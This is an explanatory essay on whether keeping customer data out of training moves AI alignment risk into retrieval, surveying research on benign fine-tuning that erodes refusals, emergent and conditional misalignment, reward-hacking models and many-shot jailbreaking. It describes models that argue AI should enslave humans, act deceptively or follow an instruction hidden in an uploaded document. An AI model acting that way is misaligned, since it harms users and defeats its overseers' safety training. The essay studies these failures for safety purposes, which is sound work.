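# Does keeping customer data out of training shift alignment risk into retrieval?

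## How customer data reaches a model that is not trained on it

Large language models are programs that generate text, and many businesses use them to answer questions about their own records, such as contracts, case files and manuals. Most of these businesses pay a provider, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude), instead of building their own model, and send it the material the model needs. Much of that material is confidential, so providers promise business customers not to train their models on it.

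Even under a promise not to train on customer data, a model must receive a contract to summarise it. Usually a search system finds the relevant passages when someone asks a question and passes them to the model with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. RAG matters for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers and users intend, because developers do much of that work before the model receives any customer's documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, observed that safety research had concentrated on models without retrieval, so little was known about how retrieval changes a model's safety.

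### Weights and context

A model produces an answer from its weights and its context. The weights are numbers inside the model that are set during training. The context is all the text the model receives for that answer.

Anthropic describes pre-training as the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word from the words before it. In post-training, human reviewers evaluate the model's responses, and their feedback makes it more useful and safer. Trained values are the dispositions that a provider's training gives a model, such as refusing to write malware. A provider or a customer can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples and changing its weights again.

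Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that models "do not store text like a database" and have no access to the original material once training is over. But whatever training leaves in the weights stays there. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that when a Claude user switches off the training setting, new chats are kept out of future training, but models Anthropic has already trained still reflect the user's earlier chats.

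The context holds the system prompt (standing instructions from the business that runs the assistant), the conversation so far, any retrieved passages, and the results of any tools the model has used. The weights stay fixed while the model processes this material, but the material can still change the model's behaviour a good deal. This is called in-context learning. For example, a model that receives five reports in an unusual format will often write the sixth in the same format, though nobody has trained it to.

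### One question through a retrieval system

In an invented example used from here on, an insurer has a 2,000-page claims manual and gives its claims handlers an assistant that runs on a provider's model. A handler types, "Does a standard home policy cover a burst pipe if the house had been empty for six weeks?"

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the manual into short passages, or chunks, and puts them in a document store, the corpus. In an older OpenAI guide to its file search tool for customers, the default chunk is 800 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and shares 400 tokens with its neighbour, so that a rule that crosses a boundary still appears whole somewhere. The software also turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

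When the handler asks a question, the tool rewrites it to suit searching and splits it into several searches if it is complicated. It looks for both matching words and similar meanings, so it can find a chunk about "unoccupied premises" even if the handler wrote "empty". A search by meaning returns each chunk with a similarity score and the name of its source file, according to OpenAI's retrieval guide. The tool then ranks the results again and adds the best ones to the context, up to 20 by default.

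At 500 words a page, the manual has a million words, or roughly 1.3 million tokens, which makes about 3,300 overlapping chunks. Even the one-million-token context window that Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists would not hold all of it. The twenty chunks the model receives total 16,000 tokens, a little over 1% of the text. If the exception for empty houses is in the chunk ranked twenty-first, the model answers without it.

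In the last step the software joins the chosen chunks to an instruction and to the question, and the model generates an answer:

r = G(instruction + documents + question)

An and colleagues write this as r = G(i ⊕ Dₖ ⊕ q), where r is the response, G the language model, i an instruction such as "answer using only these documents", Dₖ the k highest-ranking documents, and q the question. The sign ⊕ stands for the template that joins the parts. Their experiments used k = 5 and a corpus of English Wikipedia split into about 20 million paragraphs. Without retrieval, the formula becomes r = G(i′ ⊕ q), with a different instruction i′, and the answer has to come from what the weights already contain.

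G is the same model in both formulas. The insurer's manual influences the answer only through Dₖ, and it influences later answers only if the software sends the same passages again. The instruction, the documents and the question reach the model as a single input. A template can mark where the manual begins and ends, but the provider's training determines whether the model treats the manual as reference material and the system prompt as orders.

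Such a system does not use retrieval for every answer. According to OpenAI's *File search*, in the current version of the tool the model decides when to run a search. An assistant with access to the whole manual will therefore sometimes answer from its weights alone.

### Three arrangements

Retrieval is one of several ways in which the insurer's manual could come to shape a model's answers. Three are worth comparing:

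- Shared training. The provider adds the manual to the training data of a model that serves all its customers, along with material from thousands of other companies. The weights change for everyone.
- Private fine-tuning. The provider, or a cloud company, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the insurer's material, and only the insurer uses the copy. The weights change for one customer.
- Retrieval. The manual stays in a corpus and passages from it enter the context when a question calls for them. No weights change.

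A customer can combine the last two, by running retrieval on top of a private copy.

A no-training commitment rules out only shared training, which is the training of models offered to everyone. OpenAI's table of services in its API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model, has a column headed "Data used for training", and the entry for fine-tuning is "No". Fine-tuning is itself training, so the entry makes sense only if "training" there means shared training. OpenAI's enterprise privacy commitments add that custom models belong to the customer alone and that OpenAI does not share them. A 2025 version of its services agreement also lets OpenAI use customer content as needed to provide the service, which covers both a privately fine-tuned copy of a model and a retrieval system.

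Anthropic's wording is broader. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* says that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services", and that sentence makes no exception for a private copy. But Anthropic elsewhere describes the rule for the data it retains as no training without the customer's "express permission", which a customer who orders a fine-tuned copy presumably gives. Customers can also fine-tune a model through a cloud company. AWS (Amazon's cloud business) offers fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several developers, for several of Amazon's own models and for Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small Anthropic model.

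Private fine-tuning is getting harder to buy, for reasons unrelated to the promise to keep customer data out of training. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026. In July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. An insurer that is new to OpenAI and wants its own assistant now has to put its manual in the context.

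The no-training commitment also does not explain why retrieval is so common. An and colleagues list other advantages: answers based on source documents contain fewer fabrications, a business can update the corpus without retraining anything, and the assistant can cite the passage it used. Retrieval suits a claims manual that changes every quarter, whatever the contract says about training. The commitment rules out training on customer data, but many customers would not have chosen that anyway, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of retrieval's risks to the commitment.

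### Three promises and the current terms

Data isolation is an umbrella term for the measures that keep a customer's data apart from the provider's: no-training commitments, retention limits, and storage that the customer controls. Discussions of it tend to conflate three promises by the provider, which are not to train on the data, not to keep it for long, and not to let staff read it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) includes all three in its opening paragraph. The promises on retention and staff access are part of zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement for eligible customers under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. The promise on training covers enterprise customers generally.

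OpenAI has not trained on data from its API since March 1, 2023 unless the customer opts in, and the same default covers its business versions of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. For individuals on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, however, training is on by default and they have to turn it off themselves, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*

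Anthropic asks individual users to choose whether it may train on their conversations. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced this choice and did not apply the change to commercial or API customers. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, if an individual refuses, the company may still use conversations that its systems flag for safety review, including to train models for its safeguards team. Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' data by default.

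The commercial default has an exception for feedback. If an employee clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. The stored conversation excludes raw content from connectors, which link to outside sources such as Google Drive, but includes anything pasted into the chat. A claims handler who pastes in a page of the manual and then clicks thumbs-down therefore allows Anthropic to train on that page. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can turn the buttons off.

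Retention follows separate rules, which can differ for the corpus and the question. OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, and a customer needs its approval for ZDR. OpenAI's hosted document stores are not eligible for ZDR and keep their contents until the customer deletes them. If the insurer uploads its 2,000-page manual to such a store, OpenAI does not train on the manual but keeps it on its servers indefinitely. If the insurer instead runs the search on its own machines and sends only the selected passages, ZDR can cover them.

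Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Anthropic's more recent developer documentation says instead that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which require 30 days of retention. OpenAI objects that this kind of requirement conflicts with many organisations' security obligations. If Anthropic's automated systems flag content, the company can keep it for up to two years, even under zero data retention (ZDR).

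A provider can retain data without its staff reading it. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations from models with compulsory retention, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Even under ZDR, however, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and staff review them.

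Of the three promises, only the one about training concerns the weights. Deleting a prompt after the model has answered cannot change that answer, and neither can a rule about which employees may open the log. Retention and access rules matter for oversight because they determine who can later find out what the model did. A customer can have a training ban without limits on retention or access, and vice versa.

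### Alignment risk and predictability

Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts against its trained values or against its users' legitimate intentions. The insurer's assistant would act against its trained values if it helped someone forge a repair invoice with the manual's chapter on fraud in its context. It would act against its users' intentions if it came across an old memo about discouraging small claims and began steering handlers towards rejecting valid ones. A wrong answer caused by the search missing a page is not in itself misalignment, though the two can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

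Predictability is how well tests before deployment forecast behaviour in use. A provider can test G in the formula with its own instructions and questions, but the documents arrive later from a corpus that the provider may never see and the insurer edits whenever its policies change. An and colleagues concluded that a model whose training makes it safe without retrieval is not necessarily safe with it. Private fine-tuning can weaken the values the model learned in its original training, but the insurer can test the finished copy before anyone uses it.

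When a customer's data influences a model through the context instead of the weights, alignment risk could move, shrink, grow or change in kind. It merely moves if the manual causes the same failures about as often by a different route. It shrinks if a bad passage does harm only in the answers for which the search selects it, and only until someone corrects the manual. It grows if a passage placed beside the question influences the model more than the same passage would have in a large body of training text. It changes in kind if retrieval allows failures with no close counterpart in training, such as when a claimant hides an instruction in an uploaded repair estimate and the model follows it as though the insurer had written it. Several of these could be true at once, for different failures.

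The answer also depends on what retrieval is compared with. With retrieval, unlike shared training, the insurer's manual cannot affect what the model tells a hospital. Private fine-tuning protects other customers in the same way, so comparing it with retrieval depends on how strongly and how predictably the manual changes the behaviour of the insurer's own assistant under each method.

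## What fine-tuning on customer data does to trained values

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a private copy of the model on 1,000 questions from its claims handlers, each paired with a good answer. Even though none of this material is harmful, the fine-tuned copy may help with requests that the original model refused, such as one to forge a repair invoice.

Fine-tuning on entirely benign data can make a model give more harmful responses, an effect Qi and colleagues first demonstrated in 2023. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result, in which the share of harmful responses on standard safety tests could climb from under 5% to over 40%. Other groups have since found the same effect in many models. The work from 2026 is mostly about why it happens and how much it depends on the data and the training method.

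### How a harmless example can weaken a refusal

Fine-tuning repeats one small operation many times. For a question x and a desired answer y, it goes like this:

1. The model computes p(y | x), the probability that it would produce y in response to x. The loss, L = −log p(y | x), is small if the answer was already likely and large if it was not.
2. The training software computes the gradient of the loss, ∇L, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly.
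3. The software moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If θ stands for all the weights together, the new weights are θ − η∇L, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

The fine-tuning loss L has no term for refusals, but the same weights produce both the insurer's answer about burst pipes and the refusal that a forger receives. Let R be the log-probability of refusing the forger. To a first approximation, one gradient step with learning rate η changes R by −η(∇L · ∇R). The step weakens the refusal if ∇L · ∇R is positive, which means that weight changes that make the refusal more likely also make the insurer's answer less likely.

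This is plausible for a lot of business data, because every example trains the model to start answering at once. Aliev and colleagues note that safety training can depend heavily on the first few tokens of a response, where answers and refusals begin to differ. Each training step changes almost nothing, but a thousand steps in the same direction can add up to a large change, and the insurer's data contain no refusals to counteract it.

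Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured this accumulation. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones, and recorded the direction each copy's weights moved. Then they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and tracked its weights along both directions. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, drifted steadily in the harmful direction and hardly moved in the safe one.

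The model's safety score fell from about 5 to below 1, mostly late in fine-tuning. The weights had already changed a lot while the score was still around 4. A customer that tests the model partway through fine-tuning could get a reassuring result shortly before it stops refusing unsafe requests.

The same two directions give each example a risk score, which measures how much more the update from that example alone would point in the harmful direction than in the safe one. Wang and colleagues ranked the Dolly data by this score and fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples from each of five risk levels. The copy trained on the riskiest examples gave unsafe answers to 71.3% of harmful requests. The rates for the next three levels were 29.5%, 10.2% and 7.3%, and the rate for the safest was 2.6%. "Benign data" can therefore have very different effects on safety, and someone reading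 the examples would have little chance of telling the risky ones from the safe ones.

### What changes inside the model

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a large effect with far less data. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 100 examples from Alpaca, another public instruction set. Unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training beforehand helped only a little. In a copy first trained on about 10,000 additional refusals, unsafe answers rose from zero to 59.6% after fine-tuning on the same 100 examples.

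Guo and colleagues then looked inside the fine-tuned copy to find out why it refused less often. A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can measure after each layer whether the intermediate state favours a refusal or a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned copy, the refusal signal still built up through the layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. Replacing the copy's final-layer state with the one from before fine-tuning restored 96.9% of refusal's original lead over compliance. Forcing the copy to begin its response with an apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. Fine-tuning had apparently left the model able to recognise harmful requests and had mostly changed how it responded to them.

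*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah et al., 2026) suggests why this last step is so easy to disturb. Half of the responses that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives to harmful instructions begin with the same few words. In the paper's experiments, models learned stock refusals much as they learned an arbitrary fixed sentence, quickly and with little connection to the content of the request. Refusals that explained what was wrong with the particular request survived further fine-tuning modestly better. After fine-tuning on 10,000 benign examples, a Llama-3-8B model trained on explained refusals still gave harmful answers to 60.6% of test requests, compared with 79.8% for one trained on stock refusals.

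The 75.4% figure from 100 examples may not be typical. The same run cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, so a business that tested the model's quality would probably have rejected it. Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, the unsafe rate was 2.4% after training on 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. The learning rate seems to matter too. In the risk-scoring experiments, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B, but at a tenth of the learning rate that Guo and colleagues used. Even the riskiest thousand examples produced only 10.7% unsafe answers. The models and tests differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that careful training avoids much of the damage.

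### When answering harmless questions spreads to harmful ones

Some customers fine-tune a model because it refuses too many requests. The insurer's fraud team might ask how people stage a burst pipe, get a refusal, and decide to train the assistant to answer.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, studied training on harmless questions that a model tends to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. They found that the model also became more willing to answer harmful requests, but only when it had initially refused many of the training questions, so that training had to change it a lot, and when the questions had no superficial feature that would let it learn a narrow exception.

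One comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how much the second condition matters. The model initially refused more than 90% of the questions in each of two training sets. It failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the set with a superficial feature, and 69% after fine-tuning on the set without one. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large enough that considerable noise would not erase it.

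After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples designed to meet both conditions, the same model had an average harm score of 2.82 on one test, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. The average was 1.13 after fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca examples and 4.64 after fine-tuning on openly harmful ones. An automated content filter flagged none of the designed examples. The model trained on them refused 3.5% of everyday instructions, compared with 3.0% before, so a customer monitoring only ordinary use would not have noticed the change.

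A fraud team's real questions would probably meet the conditions less fully than purpose-built examples. Still, they are more worrying training data than the claims manual. The insurer could spot them before training by checking which of its training questions the original model refuses.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals does harm when someone asks it to. Emergent misalignment is broader because a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour then behaves badly in unrelated conversations, including with people who asked for nothing harmful.

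Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code. The resulting model argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, on topics that had nothing to do with programming. The experiment used three datasets:

- Insecure: a user asks for help with code, and the assistant supplies code with security holes and does not mention them.
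- Secure: the users make the same requests, and the assistant supplies sound code.
- Educational: the assistant supplies the same insecure code as in the first dataset, but the user has asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class.

Only the insecure dataset made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. The educational dataset contains the same code, so bad code alone cannot explain the result. Betley and colleagues proposed that the model generalises from what the examples imply about the assistant, which looks malicious when it gives vulnerable code to an unsuspecting user but helpful when it writes that code for a class.

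Other researchers have produced the same effect with texts of bad advice instead of code. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, produced it by removing a model's refusals in one specific domain, which links it to the loss of refusals described above. For the insurer, the most obvious source of risk would be an archive of letters in which staff misled claimants about their cover. Most business records are more mundane, and training on a claims manual is unlikely to cause severe misalignment.

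Fine-tuning a model on examples of misbehaviour in one domain can make it misbehave generally. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts failed to predict this result in a survey registered before it was known. The paper compares this general solution with a narrow one, in which the model misbehaves only in the domain of the training data. A model can learn the narrow solution, but the researchers obtained it by adding a KL divergence term to the loss, which penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from a reference.

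Without that term, training tends towards the general solution, which they found has three measurable advantages. It reaches a lower loss, so training that only minimises loss will favour it. It is also more robust, because small changes to the model degrade it less, and it affects the model's predictions on pre-training-style text more. One interpretation is that pre-training has already given the model a general notion of a malicious character, and strengthening that notion is easier than learning a new rule about when to be malicious. Different harmful datasets also led to the same internal representation of general misalignment, which a provider could look for in a customer's fine-tuned copy.

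### Conditional misalignment

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three of the usual repairs for misalignment caused by fine-tuning. They found that a repaired model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data, which they call conditional misalignment.

The first way to reduce misalignment is to mix the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. This model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions,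 but 22.3% of the time when instructed in the system prompt to format its answer as a Python string.

The second repair is to train on good data afterwards, which left little misalignment. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. That was about ten times the rate without the prompt, but most users would never encounter this behavior.

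The third is inoculation prompting, in which developers add to the training examples a statement that makes the bad behaviour look requested or expected, so that the model is less likely to generalise from it. Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude. In the experiments it suppressed misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour returned on prompts that resembled the added statement, including some harmless ones. A GPT-4.1 model inoculated with a statement that it was malicious became misaligned when its system prompt described it as a truth-seeking AI. In another experiment, even an instruction that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt could trigger the misbehaviour. Training on a model's own answers, or on its reasoning as well as its answers, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

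These results also change how to interpret the educational dataset. Its benign explanation had left some misalignment that appeared only when the prompt contained a cue. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the dataset and then asked ordinary questions framed as preparation for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned.

Retrieved text could supply such cues. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its copy on old claims letters, some of them misleading, and then runs retrieval over the same archive. Whenever a handler asks about a similar claim, the search will add passages to the context that closely resemble the training data. Safety tests with generic questions and no retrieved passages would miss any effect this has. Dubiński and colleagues put their cues in questions and system prompts, and no published test of cues in retrieved passages has turned up so far. Some effect seems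 likely, since retrieved passages are also part of the context, but a model may well react less to reference material than to an instruction.

### What repairs recover

The repairs work well, at least for refusals, and some need very little data. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added 150 refusals of harmful requests, spread across categories of harm, to 20,000 Alpaca examples and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture. The model's harm score, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 1.19, compared with 2.37 without the added refusals and 1.48 with 150 randomly chosen safety examples. Adding too many refusals made the model refuse harmless questions.

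A provider could mix examples from its own safety training into the fine-tuning data, but it rarely publishes them, so a customer who fine-tunes an open model needs a substitute. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had the model generate its own safety questions and answers, and corrected the unsafe answers. When these made up 10% of the training data, Llama 3 gave harmful answers 0.58% of the time, averaged over five fine-tuning tasks, compared with 6.28% with no safety examples.

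The effect depends heavily on the choice of examples. One public safety dataset, BeaverTails, raised the same model's rate of harmful answers to 31.6%. Adding more examples doesn't always help either. On one test, increasing the share of self-generated examples from 10% to 30% raised the rate from 0.86% to 8.07%. Mistral, which was less safe to begin with, improved from 45.5% to 13.7%, which is still high.

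Repair after fine-tuning can take just as little effort. After fine-tuning a model on 100 benign examples, Guo and colleagues brought unsafe answers back to 0% with ten safety examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000, they needed only 50. This fits their finding that the model still recognises harmful requests. Aliev and colleagues left the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attached a small network that reads the model's internal states and diverts harmful prompts to a refusal. It cut harmful responses from between 19% and 31% to below 1%, and accuracy on the customer's task changed by no more than 1% on average.

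These results all concern refusals of harmful requests. The network that Aliev and colleagues attach judges the prompt, so it would presumably let through a harmless question that an emergently misaligned model answers maliciously. Mixing and later training reduce emergent misalignment, even when the cues are present, and Dubiński and colleagues still consider them worthwhile. But an insurer that has applied them needs to test its copy with prompts that resemble its own training data, which it is well placed to do because it knows what the data were.

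### From a private copy to a shared model

Nearly all of this evidence comes from narrow fine-tunes, in which a small dataset is the last thing a model learns from. None of the experiments trained a shared model on many customers' pooled data, which is what a no-training commitment rules out, so applying the results to that practice requires further justification.

Dilution is the most obvious difference. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, the insurer's manual would make up roughly one token in eight million. Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment with as little as 5% insecure code, but that is still about 400,000 times the manual's share. It seems very unlikely that one company's manual would measurably weaken a shared model's refusals.

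The share may be the wrong thing to count, however. In the experiments on refused questions, Wang and colleagues varied the share of designed examples within a fixed set of 1,000. As that share rose from 10% to 100%, the model's rate of failing to refuse harmful requests rose from 11% to 94%, with most of the rise above a share of 70%. But when they kept all 1,000 designed examples and added up to 2,000 ordinary ones, the rate stayed at 79% or higher in all but one mixture, although the answers became less harmful on average. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different kinds of ordinary examples, but it suggests that the number of designed examples can matter more than their share. Pooling customer data dilutes patterns peculiar to one customer, but examples of patterns that thousands of customers share, such as evasive replies to complaints, accumulate.

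The order of training also differs, since a provider that pooled customer data would normally do safety training afterwards. Evidence on later repair suggests this would restore most ordinary refusals, but it might do less for behaviour that depends on context. Dubiński and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat at their training tasks and then went through safety training based on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks.

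The results may not apply to current frontier models. Most of the experiments on refusals used open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are well behind the frontier. Larger models could generalise less crudely from a few bad examples, or they could be better at picking up what the examples imply, and these experiments cannot show which.

The evidence that customer data can damage trained values is strongest for private fine-tuning, which a no-training commitment usually permits. In private fine-tuning, the model trains on the customer's data last, without other data mixed in, and the customer may not think to add any safety examples. In pooled training, the risk from any one customer looks much smaller, but a fault that wasn't caught or corrected would affect every customer's model. A habit learned from insurers' letters could then appear in a hospital's assistant whenever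 the hospital's documents looked similar. The commitment removes the risk of such spread, but the benefit depends on how well the provider's filtering and safety training would have worked without it.

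## How evidence in the context adds up to a change in behaviour

Retrieved documents can change a model's behaviour through in-context learning, although they cannot gradually weaken a refusal the way a thousand training steps can. The change depends on how much of the text supports the same behaviour, but it does not grow in proportion. A model may barely react to the first ten examples of a behaviour and then copy it most of the time after fifty.

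*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equation for how evidence in the context changes a model's behaviour. It treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which means starting from a prior probability and revising it as evidence arrives. Training sets the prior odds of a behaviour, and each example of that behaviour in the context adds evidence for it.

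### From prior odds to an S-shaped curve

Let c be one way of behaving and c′ its complement, meaning any behaviour that isn't c. For the insurer, c could be discouraging people from making small claims. If x is the context, Bayes' theorem gives the odds of c against c′ once the model has processed x:

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds. The second, called the Bayes factor, measures how much better c accounts for the context than c′ does. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Writing o for the odds on the left and b for the log of the prior odds:

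log o = b + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

For a behaviour that safety training has suppressed, b is a large negative number.

Bigelow and colleagues then assume that each example that contradicts a behaviour lowers its log-likelihood by the same amount. If all N examples in the context show c, only c′ loses log-likelihood, and it does so N times, so the evidence for c would grow in proportion to N.

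Real models get less out of each further example. Anil and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, had shown that hundreds of examples of bad behaviour in a prompt could overcome the safety training of the leading models of the time, and that the effect followed a power law in the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues build such a law into their equation by letting the nth example contribute A/n^α, where A and α are constants and α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up N of these contributions gives approximately γN^(1−α), with γ = A/(1−α), so that

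log o = b + γN^(1−α)

The probability of the behaviour is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−log o)). Plotted against N^(1−α), this is an S-shaped curve that stays nearly flat at first, climbs steeply and levels off near 100%. It passes 50% where log o is zero, which happens at the crossover point

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

The published equation has one more term, a·m, for activation steering, in which researchers add a vector of strength m to the model's internal state. Steering shifts the log odds by a constant amount whatever the context contains, so it works like a change in the prior. For an insurer that only uses retrieval, m = 0.

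### A worked case

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the log odds of the insurer's assistant discouraging a valid small claim start at −6, or about 1 to 400. Suppose also that N examples of such discouragement add √N to the log odds (γ = 1 and α = ½).

| Examples in the context | Evidence | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
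| 36 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 8 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 98% |

The first example adds 1 to the log odds but raises the probability by only 0.4 percentage points, while the thirty-sixth adds only about 0.08 to the log odds but raises the probability by 2 percentage points. This is because a given addition to the log odds changes the probability most when the two behaviours are about equally likely, and very little when one is much more likely than the other.

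A change in the prior has the same effect. If the insurer fine-tunes a private copy on its old letters and this moves the prior log odds from −6 to −4, the assistant discourages 1.8% of valid claims instead of 0.25% when there are no examples in the context. A test of fifty questions would still have about a 40% chance of finding no failures. With 16 examples in the context, however, the same shift raises the probability of discouraging a valid claim from 12% to 50%.

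So two models can look equally safe in tests with short contexts even when one is much closer to its crossover point. Such tests measure b at best. To estimate N*, a tester also needs γ and α, which requires running the same questions with several amounts of material in the context.

### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested it on five datasets of personality questions, one for each persona: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each dataset has 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The in-character answer is "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half, so a model cannot match the persona by agreeing with everything.

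The researchers placed up to 128 other questions with in-character answers before each test question, formatted as earlier turns of the conversation. They then measured the probability that the model would answer the test question in character. For each number of examples, they averaged the results over 100 random selections.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the equation's predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on average, and the predicted and actual crossover points correlated at 0.97. Two other small open models gave similar results, with crossover correlations of 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The equation also worked when the examples taught the model to swap the labels in a sentiment test, though this took many more examples.

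These are impressive fits for an equation with four adjustable constants, but the test was narrower than the correlations might suggest. The researchers tested the equation on steering strengths they had left out of the fitting, but at context lengths they had included. They did not fit it to short contexts and then predict behaviour in longer ones, which is what a provider would most like to do. Long stretches of the curve near 100% also make a high correlation easier to reach.

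An average probability of 12% could mean that every selection of 16 examples has a modest effect, or that a few selections have a very large one. The equation fits averages better than individual contexts, so an insurer could at most use it to estimate how often a certain kind of context leads to bad behaviour, not to identify which contexts do.

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues did try to extrapolate, using a related Bayesian formula and small models they trained on artificial data. They fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula had the lowest error, 0.049 compared with 0.062 for a simple power law. But when they fitted whole curves from seven real models, with 1 to 405 billion weights, formulas with no Bayesian basis did about as well. The S-shape is therefore better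 established than the explanation for it, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

The curve also appears when the evidence is less repetitive than a questionnaire. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a growing number of individually harmless facts about Hitler, such as his birthplace, written as first-person answers to questions. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its score for acceptable answers to five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100, but on a broader set of 38 questions it fell less, from 91 to 74.

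Six facts is a very early crossover. Bigelow and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-70B took on their personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. Larger models may learn faster from context. If so, results from the small models used in most of these experiments would understate how quickly a current model can change, unless better safety training more than offsets the faster learning. Size isn't the only factor, though, since GPT-OSS 120B resisted the Hitler persona more than Llama 70B did in the experiments by Berczi and colleagues.

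### What safety training can change

In the equation, safety training can make a bad behaviour less likely in two ways, separately or together. It can lower the prior b, so that the model needs more evidence before its behaviour changes, or it can make examples count for less as evidence, by lowering γ or raising α.

The difference matters most when someone can keep adding examples. If training lowers b from −6 to −12 in the worked case, the starting odds fall from about 1 to 400 to about 1 to 160,000, which is a very large improvement in ordinary conversation. But the crossover point rises only from 36 examples to 144, which would easily fit in a million-token context window. If training instead reduced γ to zero, no number of examples would reach the crossover point.

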